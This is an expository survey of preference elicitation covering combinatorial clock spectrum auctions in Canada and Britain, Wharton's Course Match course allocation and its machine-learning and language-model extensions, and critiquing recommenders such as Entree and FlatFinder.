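Suppose a company asks for the South licence in the final round, when South costs $40 million and North, a licence of the same size, costs $60 million. This choice implies that North is worth at most $20 million more to the company than South. If it raises its bid for South to the full $90 million it values the licence at, it can therefore bid at most $110 million for North. The limit never affects a company that answered honestly, but a company that values North at $130 million and asked for South for tactical reasons or by mistake can no longer bid its true value for North.

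### Two Canadian sales

Most regulators keep bids secret because they are commercially sensitive, according to *The Combinatorial Multi-Round Ascending Auction* (2022). Canada published them for two sales. In the one held in January and February 2014, it offered 98 licences around 700 MHz, seven in each of 14 regions. Ten companies took part in 108 price rounds over 22 business days, and eight bought 97 licences for C$5.27 billion.

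Sims, in *Canadian 700 MHz auction*, quotes an estimate of 109 quintillion possible combinations. Limits on how much spectrum each company could hold reduced that number, but Kroemer and colleagues calculate that a national carrier still had 18 options in each of 14 regions, which makes 18¹⁴, or about 375 quadrillion, possible packages. The rules allowed around 500 bids.

Telus made 548 supplementary bids and Bell 544, so close to the cap that they may have made more without it. The third national carrier, Rogers, made 13, and no other company made more than 32. *Data from Canadian 700MHz and 2500MHz spectrum auctions* (2017) points out that a truthful bidder would leave out only packages worth no more to it than their low opening prices. Nearly all the companies must therefore have left out packages they valued above those prices, and a package without a bid cannot win. Rogers may have lost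 little by bidding on so few, since it had wanted much the same licences in every region from the start.

Both analyses measure consistency with Afriat's efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. The index is 1 when some fixed set of values could explain the bids. In the usual version, a score of 0.9 means the contradictions disappear if the analyst counts only choices where the rejected package cost at least 10% less than the chosen one.

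| Bidder, 700 MHz sale | Supplementary bids | Price rounds (Kroemer and colleagues) | All bids (Kroemer and colleagues) | Price rounds (2017 data) | All bids (2017 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telus | 548 | 0.930 | 0.235 | 0.970 | 0.488 |
| Bell | 544 | 0.871 | 0.159 | 0.930 | 0.417 |
| MTS | 32 | 0.893 | 0.450 | 0.996 | 0.627 |
| Videotron | 24 | 0.728 | 0.493 | 0.879 | 0.560 |
| Feenix | 16 | 0.873 | 0.730 | 1 | 1 |
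| Bragg | 14 | 0.722 | 0.151 | 0.880 | 0.420 |
| Rogers | 13 | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.998 | 0.742 |
| SaskTel | 12 | 0.499 | 0.384 | 1 | 1 |
| Novus | 4 | 0.949 | 0.379 | 1 | 1 |
| TbayTel | 2 | 0.857 | 0.716 | 1 | 1 |

The two sets of scores differ a great deal. The regulator had not published the prices, so Kroemer and colleagues had to reconstruct them from the bids, and they call their scores estimates. Still, in both sets, the same six companies, including all three national carriers, are much less consistent once the supplementary bids are counted. The companies with perfect scores in the 2017 data made at most 16 supplementary bids, so they had few opportunities to contradict themselves.

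The 2500 MHz sale in 2015 raised C$755 million, and bidders' scores were better than in 2014. According to the 2017 data, seven of the eleven bidders scored 1 both before and after the supplementary round, and Telus stayed above 0.99. Bell's score fell from 0.913 to 0.712, Bragg's from 0.920 to 0.530, and rural internet provider Xplornet's from 1 to 0.578. Companies again bid on a tiny fraction of the possible packages and generally stayed below the cap. Experience may have helped the firms that had bid in 2014, but the licences and competition also differed, so two sales are not enough to show that bidders learned.

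### Why the bids were few and inconsistent

Laboratory auctions suggest that the cost of valuing packages is not the only reason for the missing bids. Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf's *Efficiency, Auctioneer Revenue, and Bidding Behavior in the Combinatorial Clock Auction* compared the format experimentally with the older simultaneous auction, and Kroemer and colleagues analysed 16 auctions from the same team's later experiments. Each of the four bidders could bid on up to 2,400 packages. The experimenters had assigned the values, so bidders did not have to work them out, but they still made only 8.3 supplementary bids on average. The allocations achieved 89.3% of the greatest possible total value, against 98.5% in the older format. Either choosing which packages to enter is a burden in itself, or bidders thought most packages had no chance of winning.

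Britain's 2013 sale had far fewer packages than Canada's, but bids were sparse there too. A large operator could bid on 750 packages, but the seven bidders averaged 39.6 supplementary bids, and Telefónica made 11. The companies had asked for an average of only 7.7 different packages each over the 52 earlier price rounds. In Austria the same year, three companies made about 4,000 supplementary bids between them, mostly for very large packages, so telecoms companies can evidently submit more than a thousand bids each when they see a reason to.

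Kroemer and colleagues suspect that operators in Austria bid as they did to raise rivals' prices. They give an example with two identical licences and two companies that each bid $5 for one. If they make no other bids, both win a licence and pay nothing, since nobody else wants one. If the second company also bids $9 for the pair, which it doesn't want, the first has to pay $4 and the second still pays nothing. A year earlier in Switzerland, one company had paid about 482 million francs and another about 360 million for almost the same licences, so operators had good reason to worry about paying much more than a rival.

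Janssen and Karamychev (2013) conclude in *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* that the format greatly increases the scope for strategic bidding, although its supporters had claimed the opposite. In *Bidding Complexities in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, Gretschko, Knapek and Wambach (2017) draw on their experience as advisers to bidders and use simple examples to show that bidding honestly on a few packages can also harm the bidder. In Canada, Bell and Telus had to divide the remaining low-frequency licences between them, and Kroemer and colleagues think they may have used the price rounds to work out how. Some small companies bid for licences outside their own regions, perhaps to keep their eligibility without raising prices at home.

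However, strategy alone may not explain the contradictions. In two theoretical models cited on the 2017 data page, companies that try to raise rivals' costs still bid consistently with some set of values, though not their own. The models leave out several features of the Canadian sales, including the large number of bidders, so they do not rule strategy out.

Budgets are another possible cause. Suppose a company asks for licence A when A costs 10 and B costs 50, then switches to B when A costs 30 and B costs 80. B's price has risen by more than A's, so a company with fixed values and enough money would not switch, but one whose board had just released more money might. This switch passes the ordinary consistency test but fails the stricter version that Kroemer and colleagues favour. The 2017 page seems to use the ordinary test, which may be why it gives SaskTel a perfect score in the price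 rounds while Kroemer and colleagues give it 0.499, though their reconstructed prices could also explain the difference. Some companies' highest bids in the 700 MHz sale also look more like spending limits set by a board than estimates of what a package was worth. Telus's was exactly C$3.75 billion, SaskTel's was exactly C$75 million, and Bell's was C$1,000 short of C$4 billion.

The scores can also fall because a company left its old bids unchanged. In an example from Kroemer and colleagues, a bidder asks for one package at $150 and, after a price rise, for another at $300. The first choice implied that the second package was worth at most $50 more than the first. If the bidder leaves both bids as they are in the supplementary round, they imply a difference of $150, which contradicts the first choice. Raising the first bid to $270 would remove the contradiction. Part of the fall in the Canadian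 scores may therefore come from incomplete answers rather than confused preferences.

There is fairly strong evidence that activity rules turn such departures into lasting losses. In the laboratory, 57.2% of supplementary bids were for packages whose bid limit was below the bidder's true value. Many of the Canadian bids were exactly at the limit. In Britain the median bid was 92.3% of the limit, and above 96% for both Vodafone and Telefónica. The true values in the British and Canadian sales are unknown, but bids clustered at or near the limit suggest that companies would have bid more.

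Kroemer and colleagues used simulations to separate the effect of missing bids from that of inconsistent ones. When simulated bidders with the laboratory values answered every price round honestly and then bid truthfully on 50 additional packages, the auctions achieved 99.1% of the possible value. When they instead repeated the human bids from the price rounds and then bid on every package as truthfully as the rules allowed, the auctions achieved only 95.0%. Inconsistent answers in the price rounds therefore reduced the value achieved by about five percentage points, which no number of later bids could recover. The human bidders achieved 89.3%, and the further loss of nearly six points came from supplementary bids they failed to make or made badly.

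Bids on 50 packages out of 2,400 can evidently be enough for an efficient allocation, if the bidder's earlier bids are honest and the bidder knows which packages to choose. Missing bids reduce the government's revenue more than they reduce efficiency, because losing bids set the winners' prices. In simulations of the British sale, revenue was 28% of the possible value with no supplementary bids, 43% with bids on 50 additional packages and 63% with bids on all of them. The efficiency of the allocation never fell below 94%.

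### Simpler questions and automated help

Canada changed the bidding language for its 2015 sale. In 2014 only one bid per company could win, so a company that wanted any of several regional packages had to enter every combination as a separate bid. The new rules allowed a restricted kind of supplementary bid that could win alongside other bids from the same company, similar to expressive bidding in procurement. Rogers appears to have won its licences this way.

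Denmark used a different format, the combinatorial multi-round ascending auction, in 2016 and again in 2019, and Norway used it in 2020. Companies can bid on several packages in each price round, including at amounts below the current prices, and winners pay what they bid. There is no separate supplementary round.

For its 3800 MHz sale in 2023, Canada used a clock auction with no supplementary round. Twenty companies won 4,099 licences for about C$2.16 billion after 98 rounds. In each round, bidders said how many interchangeable blocks they wanted in each area, and did not have to price any other packages. Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, estimated the bidders' values from these answers and simulated the auction again, assuming that each company asked for its best package at the current prices. The simulation closely reproduced who won what and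 underestimated revenue by 6–10%. This is weaker evidence of consistent bidding than it seems, because the researchers first smoothed out the rounds in which companies moved in and out of an area, and allowed each simulated company only the packages it had requested in the real auction.

They also tested asking companies to choose a low, medium or high commitment to build networks, with a lower price for a higher commitment. The choices would reveal something about the companies' building costs. In simulations with five major operators, this raised the number of licences with a high commitment by about 20% and extended coverage to another 3.3 million Canadians, while modestly reducing revenue.

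Other researchers have kept package bidding and tried to predict bidders' values for packages they have not mentioned. In *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, Brero, Lubin and Seuken use a statistical model of each bidder to estimate these values and help the auctioneer choose the next question. Researchers usually test such designs on simulated bidders, such as those generated by the Spectrum Auction Test Suite.

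In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a language model as a representative. The model questions the bidder in ordinary English, estimates the value of packages they have not discussed, and bids for them. It lowers its estimates by a quarter to avoid paying too much. The researchers tested this in nine small auctions, each with three bidders and six items, such as jams or electric scooters. A conventional questioning program took about ten exchanges per bidder to reach 75% of the greatest possible value. A language model that asked only standard questions about values and prices took four, and one that began with an open question took two.

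The same small language model, from July 2024, simulated all 27 bidders and represented them. The representative may have guessed well partly because it shared the bidder's assumptions about what people want, although Huang and colleagues found that a model from another company gave broadly similar values. An efficiency of 75% is also low compared with the laboratory spectrum auctions, and the language model was slower than the conventional program at learning a bidder's values exactly. A telecoms company's representative would need the company's network plans and cost forecasts to guess a licence's value, and would have to decide how much of that information to reveal. Huang and colleagues assumed that bidders tell their representatives the truth and left strategic answers for later work.

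## Course allocation at the Wharton School

Universities don't normally sell places in popular courses, so they need another way to decide who gets them. Each student also needs a full schedule of courses that don't clash. At the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, about 1,700 MBA students choose from up to 350 courses each semester. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) suggests that there may be hundreds of millions of possible schedules.

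Wharton used to run an auction in which students bid artificial points for individual courses and then traded places over several more rounds. Leftover points were worthless once a student graduated, unlike the money a company keeps when it loses a spectrum licence. Students therefore had to guess what each course would sell for, and someone who guessed badly could finish with plenty of points and no courses. In autumn 2013 the school switched to the system described in *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017), in which students report their preferences once and a program buys courses for them.

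### Scores, adjustments and prices

Students give each course a score from 0 to 100. They can also enter an adjustment of between −200 and 200 for any pair of courses, positive if the two are worth more together and negative if one makes the other less useful. The program then values a schedule S at

u(S) = the sum of the scores of the courses in S + the sum of the adjustments for pairs of courses in S.

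Half-credit courses count for half their score. With 350 courses there are 61,075 possible pairwise adjustments, and any that a student leaves blank count as zero. The designers considered allowing adjustments for three or more courses but decided the extra complexity wasn't worth it. Before submitting, students can see their highest-scoring schedules as calendars and change any numbers that produce an odd ranking.

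Students in the same year get almost the same budget of points. Second-year students get 5,000, plus a random amount of up to 80 to break ties. The program searches for course prices at which every student can have the best schedule they can afford, without overfilling any course or leaving many places empty in courses that students want. In effect, it runs the price rounds of a clock auction on the students' behalf. In spring 2014 the search took seven servers 48 hours.

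One student among 1,700 can hardly affect the prices, and at any given prices an honest, accurate report gets the student the best schedule they can afford. Students therefore have little reason to lie, but they can still make mistakes in their reports.

Suppose a second-year student wants two courses and scores entrepreneurship 90, venture capital 85 and negotiation 60. The first two overlap heavily, so taking both is worth 70 points less than the sum of their scores. The prices turn out to be 2,800, 2,000 and 1,500.

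| Schedule | Price | Value with the adjustment | Value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneurship and venture capital | 4,800 | 105 | 175 |
| Entrepreneurship and negotiation | 4,300 | 150 | 150 |
| Venture capital and negotiation | 3,500 | 145 | 145 |

If the student forgets the adjustment, the program buys the first schedule, the worst of the three. The student loses 45 points, or 30% of what was attainable, even though all three scores are correct. Any adjustment below −25 would have led to the right schedule, so it did not need to be precise. Forgetting it would have done no harm if venture capital had cost more than about 2,200, because the student could not have afforded the overlapping pair. But students report their preferences before they know the prices, so they cannot tell which adjustments will matter.

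### Testing the reports

Before Wharton adopted Course Match, Budish and Kessler tested whether students could report their preferences well enough for it to work. In late 2011, 132 of the school's MBA students took part across eight laboratory sessions. They tried to get the best five-course schedule they could, using both the auction and a prototype of Course Match. They chose from 25 real courses from the coming semester, each with three to five places. For Course Match, they had ten minutes to enter scores and adjustments. Their choices had no effect on their real schedules, and the only payment was a prize of $250 for two randomly chosen students per session.

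Nobody can observe a student's true utility function, so the researchers checked students' reported preferences against direct choices. Each student saw up to 19 pairs of schedules and said which was better and how strongly they preferred it. Some pairs compared the student's auction schedule with their Course Match schedule, or the student's own schedule with a classmate's. Others compared their Course Match schedule with those they would have received if their budget had been 10% or 30% larger or smaller.

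The reports matched the student's choice between two schedules in 84.4% of 1,661 comparisons, and in 92.1% of those where the student had a strong preference. About three-quarters of the students contradicted their own report at least once. In a typical contradiction, the report scored the rejected schedule 38 points, or about 13%, higher than the chosen one. Contradictions of more than 100 points, the maximum score for one course, occurred in only 2.4% of all comparisons.

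Some of these contradictions probably came from errors in the choices rather than the reports. The researchers asked students twice, at the beginning and the end, whether they preferred their auction schedule or their Course Match schedule. Of the 115 students whose schedules differed, 17 changed their answer. If errors in the two answers were independent, about 8% of answers were wrong. Without such errors, the contradiction rate would have been about 9% instead of 15.6%. This estimate is rough, because students could not say that they were indifferent, and these two schedules may have been unusually hard to choose between.

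Students were better at ranking courses than at saying how much more they wanted one than another. If a student's ten favourite courses are numbered from 1 to 10 in order of preference, a schedule with courses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 must beat one with courses 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, whatever the exact scores. But whether courses 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 beat courses 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 depends on how large the gaps between the scores are. Contradictions were 21 percentage points more common when the size of the gaps mattered. The schedules in these comparisons also tend to be closer in value, but the difference was still 15 percentage points after the researchers allowed for this.

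On average, students scored only about 12 of the 25 courses and made 1.08 adjustments. At least half made no adjustments. Reports were no less accurate when an adjustment affected one of the schedules, although this is based on only 87 comparisons. It is harder to tell how many useful adjustments students left out, as in the entrepreneurship example, because a blank may also mean that two courses don't affect each other's value.

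Students could not express some other preferences on the form. Wharton's committee thought some students wanted at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, or no long gaps between classes. Contradictions were about six percentage points more common when only the schedule ranked lower by the student's report had one of these features. The evidence for this is weak, as is the evidence that students with above-average grades made slightly fewer errors.

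### Against the old auction

Course Match still did better than the auction, but not by much. Fifty-six students preferred their Course Match schedule both times, and 42 preferred their auction schedule both times. If neither system were better, a gap this large in favour of Course Match would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The results by session were more consistent. More students preferred Course Match in six of the eight sessions, and the other two were ties. Course Match also caused less envy. Forty students wanted fewer of their classmates' schedules under Course Match, while 23 wanted fewer under the auction.

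According to the students' reports, 79 had a better schedule from Course Match and 35 from the auction. The drop from a lead of 44 to a lead of 14 suggests that mistakes in the reports removed much of Course Match's advantage. Some of that drop was inevitable, however, because Course Match picks the schedule with the highest reported value within a student's budget, and so tends to pick schedules that the student has overrated. Budish and Kessler therefore treat the figures from the reports as an upper limit on what better reporting could achieve.

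Students also found Course Match hard to understand and felt they had less control over their schedules than in the auction. Wharton kept the scores and adjustments but trained students to express how strongly they wanted each course. It let them see many more of their top schedules than the ten shown in the laboratory, and published the final prices so they could see why they had missed a course.

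### Live use

The share of students who gave one of the top two ratings for satisfaction with their schedule rose from 45% in 2013, under the auction, to 64% in 2014, the first year of the new system. The share rating the allocation as fair rose from 28% to 65%, and the share rating the system as effective rose from 24% to 53%. Popular courses also went to more students. In the auction's last autumn, 32% of second-year students got none of the 20 most expensive courses and 5% got three or more. A year later, the figures were 13% and 0%.

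There was no comparison group, and 2013 was an unusually bad year for the auction. Its effectiveness rating was 43% in 2010 and 2011, so its replacement improved on those years by 10 points, compared with 29 points over 2013. The school announced before the 2013 survey that it would replace the auction, which may have lowered that year's ratings. The questions about fairness and satisfaction with schedules were new in 2013, so they have no earlier baseline.

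The ratings are only indirect evidence that students reported their preferences well, as Budish and colleagues acknowledge. Even a poor report could lead to a better schedule than a bad auction would. The researchers don't say how many students used pairwise adjustments in these two semesters, so the laboratory figures are the best guide, although students with real course places at stake had more reason to take care.

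Some schools now ask simpler questions. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that students at Columbia Business School and the University of Toronto put courses into four priority groups and rank them within each group. They can adjust these preferences only by naming pairs of courses they don't want together. That would be enough to prevent the mistake in the entrepreneurship example, but students cannot say that two courses are worth more together.

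At other schools, students rate each course as "favorite", "great", "good" or "fair", and a hand-tuned formula turns the ratings into utilities. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes this method using data from Cognomos, which sells the system and has two of the paper's authors as directors. These questions suit people who are better at ranking than scoring. However, the formula's estimate of how much better a favourite course is than a great one is a guess, and the laboratory study found that reports were least reliable when the choice depended on such gaps.

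The same researchers developed a much faster way to find prices, which solves their largest real cases in under an hour on a laptop. This let them search for ways students could gain by lying about their preferences, and at one of three schools they found a simple lie that worked against an early version of their method. The program was designed to prevent students from envying each other's schedules. A student could give a low score to a course with spare places and appear to envy a classmate's schedule, while still being sure of getting the course. An extra rule made it much harder to gain by lying. A version of the faster method is now in commercial use.

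### Follow-up comparisons

Soumalias and colleagues propose keeping Wharton's form and then asking students to compare a few pairs of schedules, much as the laboratory study did. Their design adapts work on auctions in which statistical models predict what bidders would pay. It trains a separate neural network on each student's scores and adjustments to estimate the value of any schedule. After the program calculates provisional prices, the student chooses between two affordable schedules, and the program updates the network after each answer. It then uses the networks' estimates to make the final allocation.

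In a worked example, a student wants two of four courses, whose true values to the student are 85, 70, 50 and 40. The student scores them 75, 77, 42 and 45 and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2. From these scores, Course Match would choose courses 2 and 4, which are worth 110. When the program asks, the student says they would prefer courses 1 and 4, so the program raises its estimate for course 1 to 80 and lowers its estimate for course 2 to 72. The student then says that courses 1 and 3 are better than courses 1 and 4, and the program changes its estimates for courses 3 and 4 to 47 and 40. It now correctly chooses courses 1 and 3, which are worth 135, although three of its four estimates are still wrong.

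To choose its questions, the program keeps a ranked list of the schedules the student has already compared. It takes the most promising affordable schedule that isn't on the list and asks the student to compare it with the one in the middle. Depending on the answer, it then compares the new schedule with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and continues until the new schedule has a place. Twenty-five answers are enough to rank ten schedules, which settles all 45 comparisons between them. However, a single wrong answer can put a schedule in the wrong half of the list and give the network several false rankings at once.

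The main test of the design used 100 simulated students, who competed for places in 25 courses, nine of them popular. There were 25% more places than the students needed. The table shows the utility they obtained as a percentage of the average utility when the program has everyone's exact preferences.

| Information the program receives | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match report with mistakes | 79.3% | 41.5% |
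| The same report and 1 comparison | 80.1% | 42.6% |
| The same report and 5 comparisons | 85.2% | 49.0% |
| The same report and 10 comparisons | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| The same report and 20 comparisons | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| The same report and 10 random comparisons | 79.9% | 42.2% |
| Course Match report without mistakes | 98.8% | 72.7% |

Ten well-chosen comparisons raised average utility by 8.3 percentage points, and the next ten added only 2.6. Ten comparisons between random affordable schedules barely raised it. The last row suggests that Wharton's form can express students' preferences well enough, at least for these simulated preferences, and that most of the loss comes from mistakes in filling it in. When only one student answered ten comparisons, that student preferred the resulting schedule 78.5% of the time and the original 10.4%.

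These gains depend on how many mistakes real students make. The researchers chose the simulated error rates to match the laboratory results, but in this test the simulated reports were slightly less accurate than the real ones, at 81% against 84%. The researchers also treated the laboratory choices as correct, so any errors in those choices count as mistakes in the reports. The simulated students forget to score half of their courses, whereas some real students may have left courses blank because they didn't want them.

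The simulated students answer every comparison correctly, which seems too optimistic given the 17 changed answers in the laboratory. However, the researchers report that the gains remain high when students answer many comparisons wrongly, and that the method still helps when the reports contain about half as many mistakes. It therefore seems safer to conclude that a few comparisons would help than to rely on the exact size of the gain.

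Soumalias and colleagues chose not to share information between students' networks, because students could then influence how the program estimated their classmates' preferences and would benefit from waiting until others had answered. Chajewska and colleagues, by contrast, used earlier patients' answers to learn about new ones. The comparisons would be optional, and students could go back to their original reports afterwards. The researchers leave a university trial for future work, and suggest ending it by asking each student to choose between the new method's schedule and the one Course Match would have given them.

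### Written descriptions

Answering even ten or twenty comparisons takes effort. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a student instead write one description of what they want, which a language model uses to answer the comparisons for them. Its example is a student who wants classes close together to leave a day free, and who needs one of two similar courses but not both. Students can't directly express the scheduling preference on Wharton's form.

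For each comparison, the language model first lists the courses in both schedules and the parts of the description that apply to them. It then assesses which courses go well together and which overlap, and chooses one of the schedules. These answers train the student's network as before, but with a method that gives less weight to answers that look like errors. The program also chooses its questions differently, to account for the network's uncertainty.

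In simulations, one description raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% compared with their original reports, and students preferred the new schedule 74% of the time. When the simulated students answered twenty comparisons themselves, the value rose by 14.2%. The language models tested chose correctly at least 71% of the time. They were less accurate than the simulated students, but a model can answer many more questions without tiring the students.

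A small language model, Llama-3.1 8B, wrote the descriptions for these tests in place of real students. It worked from the simulated students' true utilities, including which courses went well together and which overlapped. The descriptions could therefore contain the information that students in the laboratory may have left out. A real student who forgets to enter an adjustment for two overlapping courses may also forget to mention the overlap in writing. A language model relying on that description would then overrate every schedule with both courses, and asking it more questions would not correct the error.

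The tests also gave every course unlimited places, so students did not compete for them. The 19.3% figure is therefore not comparable with the gains in the earlier simulations, where places were limited. Soumalias and colleagues discuss use by a university only as a possibility.

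## Recommenders that let users criticise examples

A Wharton student filling in a form has to think of every preference that might matter. Online shoppers have the same difficulty, and usually much less reason to make the effort. In the 1990s researchers began building recommenders (programs that suggest items a person may like) that ask for very little at the start. The program shows an item, such as a restaurant, and the user replies with a critique, such as "like this, but cheaper". The program then uses the critique to choose the next item.

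Decision analysts traditionally ask a long series of abstract questions instead. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, give the example of asking whether, all else being equal, it is better to have a flat of 30 square metres an hour from the centre or one of 20 square metres five minutes away. Without training, even professionals answer such questions inconsistently. Critiquing is easier because people react to a real item and mention only what they would change.

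### A search for a flat

Viappiani and colleagues describe a student who is choosing between seven places to live.

| Option | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| C | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| D | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| E | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| F | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
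| G | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

She wants a low rent, no furniture and a journey to the university of less than ten minutes, and D would suit her best. At first she mentions only the rent, so the program shows her A. She replies that she wants somewhere unfurnished. C and D are the cheapest unfurnished options, and the program shows her C. She then says that the journey should take less than ten minutes. A program that keeps all three preferences now shows her D, ending the search after two critiques.

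A program that tracks only the item on the screen goes wrong at the last step. It searches for the option most like C that is within ten minutes, and returns G, another unfurnished apartment, at 800 francs. If she then asks for something cheaper, the program takes her back to C. She could alternate between C and G indefinitely without seeing D.

Asking questions in a fixed order can also mislead the program. If it began by asking what type of accommodation she wanted, she might say "apartment" even though she doesn't care about the type, because apartments are more often unfurnished. The program would then favour C or G over D.

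To remember critiques, a program can turn each one into a penalty. Suppose a user asks for at least 30 square metres and the program tolerates a shortfall of up to five. The penalty for a flat of x square metres is then

penalty(x) = 1 if x is below 25, 0.2 × (30 − x) if x is between 25 and 30, and 0 if x is above 30.

A flat of 28 square metres has a penalty of 0.4. The program adds up the penalties from all the critiques so far and shows the flats with the lowest totals. The total is a rough utility function with its sign reversed, and it covers only the features the user has mentioned. The designer chooses the shape of each penalty, so it won't fit every user exactly. Showing several flats at once compensates for this, although Viappiani and colleagues found that this approach works less well as the number of preferences grows.

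### Preferences that form while people look

Part of the argument for critiquing comes from psychology. Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2012), in *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation*, review evidence that people often construct preferences as they make a decision, whereas decision theory usually assumes that they have stable preferences beforehand. In one set of experiments, while people were still deciding, they came to value the attributes of the option they eventually chose more highly and those of the rejected options less. If so, people may not yet have the preferences that an opening questionnaire covers, and seeing examples gives them something to base those preferences on.

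The same evidence also suggests a problem with critiquing. Users may form their preferences from a poor selection of examples. Viappiani and colleagues imagine a shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life. All the best matches weigh about three kilograms, so the shopper never thinks to ask for a lighter one. The program's choice of examples therefore matters as much as an interviewer's choice of questions.

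Who words the critique also matters. In user-initiated critiques, the user picks a feature and says how it should change, for example "at most 600 francs". In system-suggested critiques, the program offers ready-made corrections, such as a "cheaper" button. These take one click but limit what the user can express. Natural-language critiques let users write or say almost anything in their own words, provided the program can interpret it.

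### Entree and the other FindMe systems

At the University of Chicago, Robin Burke, Kristian Hammond and Benjamin Young built FindMe, a family of critiquing programs for choosing cars, films, rented flats and restaurants. *The FindMe Approach to Assisted Browsing* calls them "tour guides" because users were meant to learn about the whole range of items as well as find one they liked.

The restaurant guide, Entree, was in public use for years. According to Burke's *Hybrid Recommender Systems*, the team built it for people attending the 1996 Democratic National Convention in Chicago and then kept it running as a website. Users started with a restaurant they already knew or a short list of criteria. In Burke's example, someone enters Chinois on Main, a Los Angeles restaurant that combines Asian and French cooking. Entree suggests Yoshi's Cafe, a Chicago restaurant with the same influences. The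 user clicks "Less $$" and gets Lulu's, a cheaper restaurant that serves creative Asian food without the French influence. The user also learns that paying less in Chicago may mean giving up that influence.

The other critiques were "nicer", "more creative", "more traditional", "quieter", "livelier" and "change cuisine". After each click, Entree discarded the restaurants that didn't satisfy the critique and ranked the rest by their similarity to the current one. It compared cuisine first, and used price, quality and atmosphere, in that order, only to break ties. It did not carry over earlier critiques, so users could end up back at restaurants they had already seen, as the student did with flats.

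UCI's *Entree Chicago Recommendation Data* (2000), the public archive of the logs, contains 50,672 sessions from September 1996 to April 1999, or about 50 a day. Burke's *Semantic ratings and heuristic similarity for collaborative filtering* reports that sessions range from one to 20 interactions and typically have fewer than ten. In a sample of 6,600 sessions, only 264, or 4%, contained reactions to at least ten restaurants.

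Burke could not tell from the logs how often people found the right restaurant. He treated the last one on the screen as a success, but acknowledged that the user might have given up in frustration. He did test how much information the critiques contained. For each of 199 very active users, he mixed one restaurant the user had apparently liked with six the user had rejected, and tried to pick out the liked one using other users' reactions. His best method took account of the reason for each rejection, so it treated two people as different if one wanted somewhere cheaper than Yoshi's and the other wanted somewhere nicer. After four reactions, it was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and it clearly beat methods that counted every critique as a dislike. These users made up less than 1% of the sessions in the test data, so the accuracy figure may not apply to ordinary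 visitors. Still, a critique evidently gives more information than a thumbs-down and takes no more effort.

Burke later worked on a commercial version for any product catalogue. *The Wasabi Personal Shopper* (Burke, 1999) describes its first application, a wine-trading site still in development. A customer who had enjoyed a 1994 Pinot Noir could ask for something similar, see a 1991 bottle at $45, click "Less $$" and buy a 1988 bottle for $10 less. By then Burke was working at Recommender.com, Entree's commercial successor, which provided recommendations to online shops as a service.

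### Examples that prompt new preferences

The Automated Travel Assistant, a research program that Linden, Hanks and Lesh described in 1997, kept a model of the user's preferences. Alongside the best matches, it showed "extreme" examples, which had the highest or lowest value of some attribute. These could alert users to possibilities they had not considered.

Viappiani and colleagues object that extremes can give the wrong impression. In the student's search, the extreme example for distance is F, two minutes from the university. It costs 700 francs and is furnished, so she might conclude that living close by means giving up everything else she wants. But D is almost as close and has neither drawback. Most people also couldn't take in two extremes for every attribute.

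Their alternative is to suggest items that are not the best under the preferences stated so far but would probably become serious candidates if the user had one more preference. A serious candidate here is an option that no other option beats on one stated preference while at least matching it on all the others. When the program knows only that the student wants a low rent, D loses to the cheaper A and B. The program assumes a 50% chance that she also cares about each of the other features. If she does, it estimates the chance that her preference would favour D over both A and B as 50% for type, 20% for distance and 50% for furniture. The chance that at least one of these preferences makes D a serious candidate is

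1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.49.

C scores 0.45 and nothing else scores more than 0.13, so the program shows D straight away. Suggesting D works like asking her whether she would pay 200 francs more for an unfurnished home that is closer, but she can ignore the suggestion with almost no effort.

In simulations with 200 random items, suggestions of this kind drew out more than 90% of users' hidden preferences. A varied selection of good matches drew out 54%, extreme examples 22% and random items 5%. But the simulated users behaved as the method assumes, mentioning a hidden preference whenever it would make a suggestion the best option, so the researchers needed to test the method on real people.

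FlatFinder, a website that searched real offers of student housing, opened to the public in the winter of 2004–05. Some visitors saw the six best matches, and others saw the three best matches and three suggestions. The 63 active users went through about three rounds of critiques with either version. The average number of preferences they stated rose from 2.4 to 3.0 without suggestions and from 2.2 to 3.7 with them. Suggestions therefore encouraged people to state more preferences without making the search longer.

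A supervised trial tested whether people also chose better. Forty students used both versions, half in each order, and then read all 100 offers and named the flat they liked best. A search counted as accurate if the student had chosen that flat with the program.

| Search | Version | Accuracy | Preferences stated | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, first | Without suggestions | 45% | 5.30 | 5.60 |
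| Group 1, second | With suggestions | 80% | 6.15 | 4.55 |
| Group 2, first | With suggestions | 72% | 5.44 | 4.05 |
| Group 2, second | Without suggestions | 67% | 4.50 | 6.25 |

The researchers' headline figure, an improvement of up to 78%, is the relative increase from 45% to 80% in the first group. Practice could explain part of that increase, although the second group did no better on its second attempt. Comparing only the two groups' first searches removes the effect of practice and leaves a gap of 27 percentage points. With about 20 people in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. Suggestions probably help, but the trial was too small to show how much.

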